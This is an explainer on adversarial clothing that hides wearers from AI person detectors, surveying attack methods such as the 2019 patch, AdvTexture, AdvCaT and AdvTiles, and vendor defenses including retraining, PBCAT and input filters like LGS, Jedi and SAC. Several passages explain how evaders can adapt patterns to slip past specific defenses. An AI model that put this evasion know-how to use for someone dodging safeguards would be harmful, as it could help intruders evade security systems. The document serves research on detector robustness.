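# How Surveillance Vendors Can Harden Detectors Against Published Adversarial Clothing, and Why Moving First Costs the Wearer

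## How a printed pattern hides a person from a camera

Adversarial clothing carries a computed pattern chosen so that an AI camera's software fails to detect the wearer, though people nearby can still see them. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Since 2019, researchers have moved from a patterned square of cardboard to patterned T-shirts, dresses and camouflage suits. The companies that make the camera software can respond to a pattern by updating the software, but the pattern on a shirt is fixed once it is printed.

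Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes a camera whose software drew a green box labeled "PERSON" around the reporter. The box vanished when the reporter held up a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes, made by the artist Simon Weckert, and came back without it. Weckert (2026), in *Digital Camouflage*, reports training the pattern with an academic group's open-source code and testing it against YOLO, a family of open-source detectors that underlies much commercial video analysis. The work was prompted by a police project at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin subway stop, where software now analyzes the camera footage.

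The company behind the cameras could install a new model a month after somebody buys the shirt. The shirt was already something of a guess, since Weckert fitted it to YOLO and no outsider can test the Berlin system. By the time of the update, the company may also have photographed the shirt and added it to its training images. The city is also planning years ahead. Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport's *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026), a report from Berlin's interior department to the city parliament, estimates 2.47 million euros of investment and 2.13 million of running costs through 2030 for the cameras at Kottbusser Tor and similar places.

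The *operator* is whoever runs the cameras, here the Berlin police. The *vendor* makes and updates the camera or its analysis software. Polizei Berlin's *PolBln 057_26 KI-Videoschutz kbO EU* (2026), the official contract notice, names the German IT company adesso SE as the winner, at about 2.36 million euros. According to Weckert's page, the manufacturer is a secret. Both could be right, because the notice names the contractor but not the detection model inside the product.

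An *evader* is a person who wears something meant to stop a camera system from detecting or recognizing them. The term is neutral and covers a protester who doesn't want the police to log their attendance, a passer-by who dislikes machine analysis, and a burglar. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) warns that intruders such as the burglar could sneak past a camera behind a small cardboard plate. The same pattern works for all of these people, so a vendor who defends against the burglar also defends against the protester.

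### What a person detector outputs

A person detector takes an image, draws a box around each person in it and gives each box a confidence score. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a coarse grid and makes five guesses for every grid cell. Each guess consists of a box (position, width and height), an *objectness* score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class of object, such as person or teddy bear. Most of the guesses have scores near zero.

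The software turns these guesses into detections by keeping only the boxes that score above a *confidence threshold*. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian in a grey coat whose box scores 0.83 is detected. When the same pedestrian wears an adversarial shirt, the box in the same place might score 0.31, so the software discards it and the operator gets no detection. The shirt only has to lower the score of every box that would otherwise fit the wearer to below the threshold. It doesn't have to blend into the background or make the wearer look like something else. The vendor can lower the threshold to 0.25, which brings back the pedestrian's box but also lets in false boxes on coat racks and shadows.

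In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, Weckert explains that a detector learns only what humans look like across millions of training images, not what a human is. To the detector, a person is "a bundle of visual statistics" made up of edges and textures in the early layers, and a head-and-shoulders silhouette or the unbroken outline of a body in deeper ones. Strong colors and overlapping shapes can drown out those cues. This is a fair lay account, but it doesn't explain which shapes will work, and Weckert himself says nobody can find them by eye.

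A missed detection matters because other software often depends on it. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper on military surveillance, says detectors are often the first stage in a chain that alerts human operators or later components. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* says the Kottbusser Tor software focuses on violence such as hitting or kicking. To classify a punch, software presumably has to detect the person first.

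A person detector determines whether somebody is there, and face recognition, a separate and later step, determines who it is. Face recognition software finds a face, converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with lists made from known faces. If a system searches for faces only inside the boxes drawn by the person detector, a shirt that removes the box also prevents face recognition. Other systems search the whole image for faces, and there the shirt does not hide the wearer's identity. Attacks on face recognition are therefore worn on the face, like the printed eyeglasses in earlier work that Thys and colleagues cite. Weckert calls the shirt "not a promise of anonymity".

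### The cardboard patch of 2019

Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and color. Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven made what they believed was the first such attack on a class as varied as people. They used an *adversarial patch*, a printed image of limited size computed to make a model fail. It measured about 40 by 40 centimeters, and the person hiding from the camera held it in front of their body.

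The researchers computed it in a loop. They ran YOLOv2 over photographs of pedestrians to get a box for every person, pasted the current patch (random pixels at the start) onto the middle of each person, and ran the detector again on the altered photographs. From the output they took the highest objectness score left in the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally works out how a network's weights should change during training, can equally well work out how each pixel of the patch should change to bring that score down. So they froze the weights, adjusted the pixels slightly and went round again. (Vendors who retrain a detector on such images do the reverse and adjust the weights.)

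A patch that minimizes the score and nothing else may be impossible to print, or so noisy that a camera blurs it away. The quantity that the loop minimized therefore had three terms:

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up the distances between each pixel's color and the nearest printable color. L_tv, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so smooth images score better than speckled ones. The weights α and β set how much L_nps and L_tv count, and the researchers chose them by experiment.

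Before each pasting, the loop also randomly rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, resized it, added noise, and varied its brightness and contrast. A pattern that lowers the score on average over many such distortions is more likely to work with a real camera in real light. Because the loop did not vary the patch's position much, the patch worked less well away from the center of the body, where most of its failures occurred.

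Minimizing objectness alone worked best. Minimizing objectness multiplied by the "person" score produced, in one run, a patch that looked like a teddy bear, and the detector identified it as one. Thys and colleagues measured recall, the share of people that the detector still finds, at a threshold of 0.4. Recall without a patch was 100% because they used the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the reference. A patch of random noise lowered it to 87.14%, minimizing the "person" score alone to 77.58%, and minimizing objectness alone to 26.46%. These figures are for patches pasted into photographs. For the printed patch, they provide video footage in which it works "quite well", but no recall figure.

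### Counting hits and misses

Later papers mostly use two other measures, and they can disagree about the same shirt.

*Average precision* (AP) scores detection quality from 0 to 100 without fixing a confidence threshold, and a higher AP under attack means a better defense. For a photograph of two people, a detector might output a correct box with confidence 0.9, a false one at 0.7 and a correct one at 0.6. At each correct box, we calculate the share of boxes so far that are correct, which is 1 out of 1 for the first person and 2 out of 3 for the second. The average is 0.83, so AP in this simple version is 83. If an adversarial shirt removes the second person's box, that person contributes zero and AP falls to 50.

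*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test images in which the attack hides the person. If a wearer walks through 100 frames of video and the detector misses them in 85, the ASR is 85%. Unlike AP, ASR depends on the threshold. Suppose the shirt in the photograph above lowers the second person's score from 0.6 to 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5 the attack has succeeded, yet AP remains 83 because the order of the boxes has not changed. To avoid relying on a single threshold, some researchers report the mean ASR over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

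An attack success rate (ASR) also needs a baseline, because detectors sometimes miss people in ordinary clothes. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), clothing designed to defeat heat-sensing cameras reached an ASR of 80.11% indoors. In the same test, the rate was 7.12% for ordinary clothing and 26.53% for a random pattern, so part of the effect did not come from the optimization.

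### From a patch to a whole garment

A patch on the chest works while the chest faces the camera, but when the wearer turns, the camera sees a bent fragment. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that repeating the patch all over the cloth does not help enough, because the camera then sees pieces of several patches and no complete one. The 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's AP from 100 to 35.2, but random cuts from a cloth tiled with the same patch lowered it only to 82.7.

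AdvTexture is *adversarial clothing* in the full sense because the pattern covers the whole surface and any piece of it should work as an attack. The method first trains a generator network whose layers treat every location alike, so that pieces from anywhere on the cloth have the same statistical properties. It then searches for the most effective small unit that repeats without a visible seam. Random cuts from this texture lowered AP to 36.2, almost as low as the intact 2019 patch did.

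The group printed the texture on polyester and had a tailor make clothes from it. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera two meters away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Against YOLOv2, the mean attack success rate was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt, roughly in line with how much of the texture the camera could see. The T-shirt's rate fell from 79.1% at 1.6 meters to 25.7% at 7 meters.

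AdvTexture is also garish. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses camouflage instead, so that people would not stare at the pattern. Its method, AdvCaT, uses a Voronoi diagram to divide the cloth into polygons, each containing the points nearest to one control point, and fills them from a small set of colors. The optimization moves the control points, so the result is always a camouflage print. In a survey, 93 people rated its naturalness at 4.89 out of 7, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary prints.

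The group rendered the pattern on a 3D model of a clothed person instead of pasting it flat onto photographs, and warped the virtual cloth during the optimization to imitate folds and movement. Against the detector Faster R-CNN, real clothes made with the warping had an attack success rate of 85.94%, compared with 19.27% for clothes made without it and zero for random camouflage.

The 2023 paper also showed that a pattern's measured success can depend heavily on how a test counts detections. Tests usually counted a person as found only if the overlap between the detector's box and the person's true outline box, divided by the total area the two cover, was at least 0.5. Under that rule, AdvTexture hid people from Faster R-CNN in 99.98% of rendered test images. When Hu and colleagues lowered the requirement to 0.1, the figure dropped to 21.73%, while AdvCaT stayed at 99.21%. Apparently the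 detector had often drawn a box around the AdvTexture wearer, but the box fit badly. The looser rule seems right for surveillance, because an operator waiting for an alarm would hardly care about the fit.

### What the attacker knows about the model

All the results so far depend on how much the attacker knew. *White-box access* means having the model's internals. Thys and colleagues had it because anyone can download YOLOv2, and they needed it to trace the score back to the pixels. *Black-box access* means having at most the model's outputs. The owner of a home camera that displays "person, 0.8" can hold up one picture after another and watch how the score changes, but outsiders at Kottbusser Tor can't see any outputs.

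A *transfer attack* is computed on one model and used against another. The AdvTexture T-shirt computed on YOLOv2 had a mean ASR of 74.3% against YOLOv2 and 52.6% against its successor, YOLOv3. Its ASR against Faster R-CNN was zero, meaning the detector found the wearer in every frame even at a threshold of 0.9. A shirt computed on Faster R-CNN transferred better, with an ASR of 93.0% against Faster R-CNN and 61.7% against YOLOv2. A software update that puts a new model on the camera also turns a white-box attack into a transfer attack, even if the vendor has never heard of the shirt.

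An *adaptive attack* is computed against the defended model, with knowledge of the defense. For example, a vendor might add a filter that finds loud, square patches and blanks them out, so old patches fail. An evader who knows about the filter can rerun the optimization with an extra term that penalizes any pattern the filter would detect, and the new patch may get through.

### AdvTiles and the state of attacks in 2026

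The strongest camouflage of this kind, *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026), is built from small square tiles. Wang, Long and colleagues argue that a Voronoi print is hard to refine locally because moving one control point reshapes a whole region. Their optimization adjusts the shapes inside each tile and where each tile goes on the cloth at the same time. It penalizes the detection score, overusing a few tiles, mismatched edges between neighboring tiles, and color jumps at the seams. A renderer puts the cloth on a 3D human model, seen from varying angles and distances against street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and night.

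Wang and colleagues tested their pattern against ten detectors, from Faster R-CNN (2015) to YOLO26 (2026), and report an average attack success rate of 86.2%. It reached 97.5% against YOLOv5, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. AdvTexture, which is tiled over the whole garment, reached 96.9% in the same comparison, so the advance over 2022 is mostly that a pattern that looks like camouflage can now be about as effective. Transfer between detectors has also improved, though unevenly. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 scored 97.2% against FCOS, 75.8% against YOLOv5 and 63.2% against YOLO26.

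Distance still matters, as the ASR in rendered scenes shows:

| Distance to camera | AdvTiles | AdvCaT | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 95.9% | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| 6.0 m | 93.0% | 42.0% | 30.1% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 33.5% | 30.1% |
| 9.0 m | 60.8% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

At nine meters AdvCaT did slightly worse than camouflage that nobody had optimized. AdvTiles was still clearly ahead at that distance but falling quickly, and many street cameras watch people from farther away. The viewing angle mattered less: the attack success rate stayed above 95% from every side of the body and was 88.9% with the camera looking down at 30 degrees. The group also made real clothes, which hid their wearers in more than 90% of frames at most viewing angles.

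Comparing such numbers across papers is risky. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents a rival camouflage, lists AdvTexture at 12.08% against Faster R-CNN, while the AdvTexture group measured a mean ASR of 93.0% against the same detector with a real shirt. The test scenes and counting rules differ, and perhaps also the model used to optimize the pattern. Researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to tune older ones carefully, so rankings within one paper also deserve some suspicion.

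All ten detectors in the AdvTiles test are standard research models, and none has undergone *hardening*, which means any change to a model or its surrounding software that makes known or expected attacks fail. The 86.2% figure applies to an evader who encounters the software before anyone has responded to the pattern.

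## Training detectors on known and simulated patterns

A vendor can retrain its person detector in two ways to find people wearing adversarial shirts. It can *fine-tune* the existing model, which means continuing its training on pictures of people wearing a published design. This requires the shirt, or at least an image of its pattern. It can also use *adversarial training*, in which the training program computes new attacks against the model while the model is still learning. The vendor can do this before anyone has designed a shirt.

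### Retraining on one published design

If somebody posts a new pattern online and sells T-shirts with it, the vendor can buy one, film a few employees walking around in it, and pay someone to draw the correct box around them in each frame. Or it can render the pattern on a 3D model of a person against street scenes, as Hu and colleagues did when they designed their camouflage, so that the software can compute the correct box automatically. The vendor then resumes training from the current weights, mixing these pictures with ordinary ones so that the detector doesn't get worse at everything else.

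Nobody seems to have published a test of this with a garment, so we don't know how many photographs the vendor needs, or how many body shapes, distances and camera angles they have to cover.

The nearest measurement is for square patches pasted into photographs. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) retrained YOLOv5 on 50 patches that they had computed against it. IPG, or incremental patch generation, is their faster way of computing patches. They report 2,345 images for the 50 patches, which is probably the number per patch, since 50 times 2,345 is almost exactly the size of the photo collection they used. They didn't try smaller numbers, so a vendor may need far fewer. Half of the training images had a patch.

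Retraining reduced the share of objects that the patches hid from the detector from 62.1% to 16.2%. Lee and colleagues then optimized new patches against the retrained detector, and these hid 58.8%. The patches were large, and a patch of random noise had hidden 52.5% of objects from the original detector, so optimization had added only about ten points. Noise hid 17.8% from the retrained detector. The retrained detector had apparently become good at detecting objects despite large squares in general, but it was still vulnerable to someone who could run the optimization again.

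On a stricter version of AP, the retrained detector scored 75.5 on images with the training patches but only 46.8 on images without any patch. This is odd, because covering part of an object should make it harder to detect. The two sets of test images may have differed in some other way, or the detector may have learned to treat a patch as a sign that there is an object underneath. A vendor targeting one particular shirt might not mind this shortcut much, although the camera would then raise a false alarm whenever the shirt hung in a shop window.

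In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated the contest between evader and vendor. They computed a patch against YOLOv10, retrained YOLOv10 on it, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and continued this way for five rounds of retraining. During training they put a patch on only a quarter of the people, because a detector that sees the patch too often may take it for a normal part of a person. They tested the detectors on patches made by the same method but not used in training.

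Retraining with one new patch per round helped little. A plain grey patch lowered AP from 59 to 52 just by covering part of the person, and the adversarial test patches lowered it by another 10 points on average, with no clear improvement from round to round. With three patches per round, the detector resisted patches like the ones it had just trained on, but did worse against patches from the previous round. Keeping all the old patches in the training set fixed this, so a vendor has to keep last year's shirts in its collection when it adds this year's. Even then the detector recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

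Generating a large collection of patterns also takes computing time. Bayer and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours per patch on a high-end consumer graphics card. Lee and colleagues needed 49 hours for one patch with the conventional method and 113 hours for 25 patches with their own. A vendor could instead start from a public collection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) provides one with 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. Retraining existing defenses on it raised AP by 15.09 points, but adaptive attacks still got past them.

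### Adversarial training as a formula

Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst attack:

θ* = arg min_θ E_x [ max_{B(δ) ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In this formula, x is a training image and y is the list of its correct boxes and labels. The attacker's change to the image is δ, which has one number for every pixel and color channel. B(δ) measures the size of that change, and ε is the largest size allowed. The detector with weights θ is f_θ, so f_θ(x + δ) is its output on the altered image. The loss L grows as this output gets further from y. The "max" is the largest loss that any permitted change can cause, E_x averages that loss over all training images, and "arg min" gives θ*, the weights for which the average is smallest.

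The 2019 cardboard patch came from an inner search, the "max" over δ in the formula. Fine-tuning on a published design skips that search and fixes δ to one pattern. Suppose the loss is 5 for both pattern A and pattern B, and the vendor fine-tunes on A. The loss for A might drop to 0.5 while the loss for B drops only to 4.8. The vendor's training log would show 0.5, but the "max" would return 4.8, and an evader who searched again with the new weights would find pattern B.

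Training programs can't solve the inner search exactly, so they approximate it with the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Researchers have mostly done this with noise over the whole image that is too faint for people to see. In that work ε is 4/255, or four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

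Two methods of this kind, MTD and AdvOD, serve as the baselines for later work. MTD, from *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), adapted the formula to detectors, which have to both classify and locate objects, by computing the noise from the losses of both tasks. AdvOD comes from Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. They found that earlier hardened detectors were less robust than they had seemed. They also found that robustness depends heavily on the *backbone*, the large first part of the network, which turns pixels into features and which developers usually train beforehand on a classification task. If the backbone has already gone through adversarial training, adversarial fine-tuning of the whole detector is fast and works much better.

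Faint noise is an odd substitute for a shirt, which changes fewer pixels but can change them completely. *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, by Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, was an early attempt to train detectors on patches instead. Their patches make a detector report an object that isn't there, whereas a shirt is meant to hide a person. They trained the detector in alternation with a second network that generated new patches. For Faster R-CNN, mean AP over ten object classes rose from 3.86 to 33.06 against patches computed on the original model, close to the 36.39 for a patch of random noise. Patches computed on the original model but with a different visual style still reduced it to 9.71. Against patches computed on the retrained detector, it was 5.63, hardly better than before. Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator did not produce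 enough different attacks.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) presented *PBCAT* (patch-based composite adversarial training) at ICCV, a major computer vision conference. Their method combines patches with faint noise. They trained on MS-COCO, a standard collection of about 118,000 everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labeled objects and no adversarial clothing.

During training, the program puts a square patch inside each pedestrian's correct box with a probability of one half. The side of the patch is about 0.28 times the diagonal of the box, so a box 100 pixels wide and 240 high gets a 74-pixel patch. The program picks the position at random, more often near the middle than near the edges, because if the patch always sat in the same place, the detector could work out the box from the patch alone. The other half of the boxes get no patch, so that the detector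 remains good at detecting ordinary people.

The program divides the square into an 8 by 8 grid of sub-patches, each about nine pixels wide, and keeps the 32 with the largest average gradient size. A large gradient means that changing those pixels would hurt the detector a lot, so this concentrates the attack where the detector is weakest. Within these scattered sub-patches, the attack can change a pixel by up to 64/255, about a quarter of the full range. A printed shirt has no such limit, so the training attacks are milder than real ones in this respect.

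Then the program adds faint noise to the whole photograph, up to 4/255 per pixel. This is supposed to prepare the detector for clothing, which covers much more of a person than a patch does. The obvious alternative would be a bigger patch, but Li and colleagues found that training then broke down, with slow progress and poor robustness. They guess that a big patch destroys too much of the information about the person. The complete change to the image is

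δ = Apply(δ_p ⊙ M, x) + δ_g

where δ_p is the patch, M is a grid of ones and zeros that marks the 32 surviving sub-patches, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, "Apply" pastes the result into the photograph x, and δ_g is the faint noise.

Adversarial training normally takes several passes through the network to build the attack and then another to update the weights. PBCAT reduces this computation with a technique from an earlier method, FreeAT, that gets the gradients for both the pixels and the weights from a single backward pass. It shows the detector the same batch of photographs eight times in a row, and the attack grows with each repetition while the weights adapt. To make up for the repetitions, training goes through the whole collection only one-eighth as often.

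Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD. Li and colleagues call the training time comparable to that of standard training, but they report no timing for an ordinary run. The extra hours went mostly into choosing patch locations, which their code does on the slower main processor. Earlier patch-training methods were designed for image classifiers and would need more passes for every additional object in the picture, so they would be very slow on a photograph of a crowd.

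Two of the authors, Yingzhe He and Jie Shi, work at Huawei Technologies, the Chinese electronics company. The paper doesn't mention any product that uses PBCAT, but the code is public, so any vendor can try it. The corresponding author, Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University, also co-wrote the papers on AdvTexture, AdvCaT and AdvOD. His group probably knows how to run its own attacks properly against its defense, but both clothing patterns in the tests come from one laboratory. In a note on social impact, Li and colleagues concede that better detectors could lead to more intrusive surveillance, but say they believe the gain in security generally outweighs this.

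### Results against attacks on the hardened detector

For every defense, Li and colleagues computed new adaptive attacks with full access to the model. They pasted AdvPatch, the 2019 cardboard patch, into photographs of pedestrians. For AdvTexture and AdvCaT they rendered a 3D person in patterned clothes against 130 test backgrounds. The figures are AP for Faster R-CNN:

| Training method | Photographs without attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
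|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

In the two clothing columns, which matter most here, PBCAT raises the score from almost nothing to more than half without using any garments in training. In the same test, none of the ten defenses that filter the image, look for patches or suppress unusual signals inside the network scored above 6.0 against AdvTexture. MTD would probably have scored higher if Li and colleagues had run it with the specially trained backbone.

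Some of PBCAT's gain in the AdvTexture column may come from better-fitting boxes rather than from finding more people, because AP here uses the usual overlap rule, under which a badly fitting box counts as a miss. The AdvCaT column doesn't have this problem, because AdvCaT hid people under the looser rule too.

Detectors remained vulnerable in both results. The hardened detector scored 92.5 on rendered people without an adversarial pattern, so an evader who has the model can still lower its score by more than 30 points.

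Li and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method missing:

| Parts of PBCAT in use | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Patches, noise and choice of sub-patches by gradient | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

The last row is the complete method, so its AdvTexture figure should match the 60.2 in the main comparison. It doesn't, and Li and colleagues don't explain why, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

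A detector trained on patches alone did about as badly as one with no defense, even against AdvPatch, which is itself a patch. The program computed those patches during training, so they changed along with the model. A vendor who trains only on a fixed folder of known patches has less variety and should expect to stop little beyond those patches. Training on the faint noise, which doesn't look like anything a person could wear, brought the biggest improvement against AdvPatch. However, every attack in the experiment was new and adaptive, so it didn't test how well these defenses work against old shirts.

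The method is also sensitive to its settings. Keeping a random half of the sub-patches gave an AP of 14.2 against AdvTexture. Keeping the 70% with the largest gradients gave 19.0, and keeping the top 30% gave 43.7. Li and colleagues don't say whether they chose the 50% setting by looking at these scores. If they did, which seems likely, then 60.2 is a somewhat optimistic estimate of how PBCAT would do against a pattern from another laboratory.

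### Other detectors and ordinary pedestrians

PBCAT's results vary a lot between detectors. On DN-DETR, a newer detector built on the transformer architecture, its AP was 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture, while AdvOD scored close to zero against both. On FCOS, a simpler detector that finds objects in a single stage, PBCAT reached 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT. Li and colleagues stress that PBCAT beat AdvOD by 28.1 points against AdvPatch on FCOS, but its score of 58.0 was about four points higher than the 53.9 FCOS reached with ordinary training.

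The loss on ordinary photographs was small, from 96.2 to 95.4 for Faster R-CNN, but it could still matter to a vendor because nearly everybody who walks past a camera wears ordinary clothes. Suppose a hardened detector misses one more ordinary pedestrian in a thousand, and one pedestrian in a hundred thousand wears an adversarial shirt. The update would then miss a hundred more ordinary people for every shirt wearer it could newly detect. It would be a bad choice for a city that counts pedestrians, but a warehouse owner with an intrusion alarm might well want it, since the few people in such shirts are the ones the owner worries about.

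Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO model, which is a serious gap for commercial vendors. They left YOLO out because its models have custom backbones, nobody had released adversarially trained versions of those backbones, and training one from scratch was beyond the scope of the project.

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard this is. The team applied AdvOD's recipe to YOLOv8. Making the original backbone robust greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, so they replaced it with the ResNet-50 backbone that the other detectors use. The resulting detector scored 57.4 against adaptive AdvTexture and 51.4 against AdvCaT, but only 66.3 on unattacked photographs, where the hardened Faster R-CNN scored 96.0. The patch retraining of YOLOv5 and YOLOv10 described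 above lowered AP on ordinary images by a point or less. For now, a vendor with a YOLO product can retrain on known patterns with little loss of ordinary accuracy, or get broad robustness with a loss that few customers would accept.

Adversarial training looks less effective in papers that propose attacks. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), on clothes that hide the wearer from heat-sensing cameras, tried five defenses including adversarial training, and the best raised AP only from 12.3 to 36.8. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested eight defenses, also including adversarial training, on detectors that combine an ordinary and a thermal camera, and the clothes kept an attack success rate of at least 70% against all of them. People who design an attack have little reason to get the most out of a defense, so these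 figures probably understate what a determined vendor could achieve.

### Real clothes on video

The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, indoors and outdoors. The undefended Faster R-CNN often missed the wearers, but the PBCAT version found them in most frames. Li and colleagues give no count.

Zhang and colleagues report a test on filmed garments for AdvOD, but not for PBCAT. They took 192 frames per pattern from videos with two scenes and three actors in each scene. The garments had been computed on the undefended Faster R-CNN, which scored an AP of 0.23 on the AdvTexture frames and 5.94 on the AdvCaT frames. The adversarially trained detector scored 99.01 and 100, although its training had included only faint noise and neither garment. This suggests that a vendor can defeat existing shirts without collecting them.

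However, Zhang and colleagues did not test an ordinary Faster R-CNN retrained from a different starting point, so we can't tell how much of the 99 points comes from adversarial training and how much from having different weights. Adversarial clothes often stop working when the model changes for any reason, as the AdvTexture shirt did between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. The wearer gets detected either way, but the vendor would like to know whether a routine update would have been enough.

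The near-perfect scores also depend on the evader not having the adversarially trained detector. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made clothes to fool that detector. These hid the wearer in 76.56% of frames, compared with 5.47% for clothes made to fool the undefended detector.

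## Finding and removing the pattern before detection

Some vendors can't retrain their person detector, for example because they license it from another company. They can instead add a separate step that finds an adversarial pattern and makes it harmless. Most of these add-ons edit the image before it reaches the detector. Others limit unusual signals inside the network, or make the detector report patches as well as people.

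Most add-ons depend on a signal that distinguishes adversarial patterns from ordinary scenery, such as sharp edges or an unusual mix of colors. An evader whose pattern works without that signal can get past them. Researchers designed nearly all of these methods for a patch on the chest, and most do badly when the pattern covers the whole body.

### Sharp edges and disorder in the image

LGS, short for local gradients smoothing, relies on sharp changes between neighboring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, measure at each pixel how quickly the image x changes along its two directions, a and b:

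‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

(This is not the gradient used in training.) They rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, call it g, and divide it into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. Any block whose average is 0.1 or less goes to zero, so LGS mostly leaves isolated edges alone. The network then receives

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ·g(x))

with λ set to 2.3 and λ·g capped at 1. A pixel with g = 0.1 in a surviving block keeps 77% of its brightness, and a pixel with g above 0.44 turns black.

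Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on an image classifier, not a person detector. Small noisy patches reduced the classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%, and LGS raised it to 70.90%. On images without a patch, LGS lowered accuracy by about four and a half percentage points.

A smooth pattern lacks the signal that LGS relies on. The 2019 cardboard patch was already fairly smooth because its optimization penalized differences between neighboring pixels. In *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (2021), Chiang, Chan and Wu computed patches against an unprotected YOLOv3 and then switched LGS on. AP was 73.3 against ordinary patches and 58.5 against patches optimized to be smooth. An evader does even better by including LGS in the optimization. Zhang and colleagues did this with the cardboard patch in their 2026 paper on spectral decomposition, and Faster R-CNN scored 24.76 with LGS, compared with 36.99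 without any defense.

Jedi relies on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixels in a small window are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in the window that have brightness i. A plain grey wall has an entropy of 0 bits, a checkerboard of two flat shades has 1 bit, and random noise with 256 shades has close to 8. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial patches had, on average, roughly 30% higher entropy than random pieces of ordinary photographs.

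Jedi measures entropy in a window that slides over the image and keeps the places above a threshold. The threshold depends on the image, because a busy street has more entropy than an office. Jedi then discards small scattered spots, which are mostly edges of ordinary objects, and a small network fills out the remaining spots to estimate the patch's likely shape. Jedi paints over that shape from the border inward, using the colors around it.

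Jedi worked well on indoor footage, where patches had reduced AP from 91.47 to 39.60 and the defense raised it to 88.21. On INRIA, a standard collection of outdoor pedestrian photographs, patches reduced AP from 53.22 to 12.17, and Jedi raised it only to 28.03. The difference is probably because outdoor scenes contain a lot of natural disorder, and many surveillance cameras film such scenes.

A pattern with few colors has low entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues tried to beat Jedi by merging the colors of a patch until its entropy fell below a limit. The patch got past Jedi more often, but its success rate against an image classifier fell from 64% to 8%. They suspect that a patch needs high entropy because it has to pack a lot of information into a small area. Even if they are right, the same may not hold for a garment, which has much more area. AdvCaT, for example, is a camouflage print with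 only a few colors.

### Segmenting the patch and erasing it

A vendor can also train a second network to recognize patches, rather than choosing a signal in advance. *Segment and Complete* (2021) presents such a defense, SAC, in which a network called the segmenter labels every pixel of an image as patch or background. Because these labels can have gaps, a second step completes them into a full shape, and SAC removes everything inside that shape before detection. The completed shape provably covers the entire patch as long as the segmenter mislabels no more than a certain number of pixels. Training includes attacks on the segmenter so that it can cope with evaders who know about it.

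The guarantee doesn't help when the segmenter misses the pattern. In the tests of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the benchmark mentioned earlier under retraining, SAC's segmenter missed patches that look like a dog. AP was 73.48 without a defense and 73.47 with SAC. The dog patches were also much weaker than the cardboard patch, which reduced AP to 33.89, so the evader gives up some strength to get past the filter. NAPGuard, a 2024 method that trains a patch detector for natural-looking patches, raised AP on the dog patches to 81.26, but it marks patches with rectangles, so it does worse on irregular shapes.

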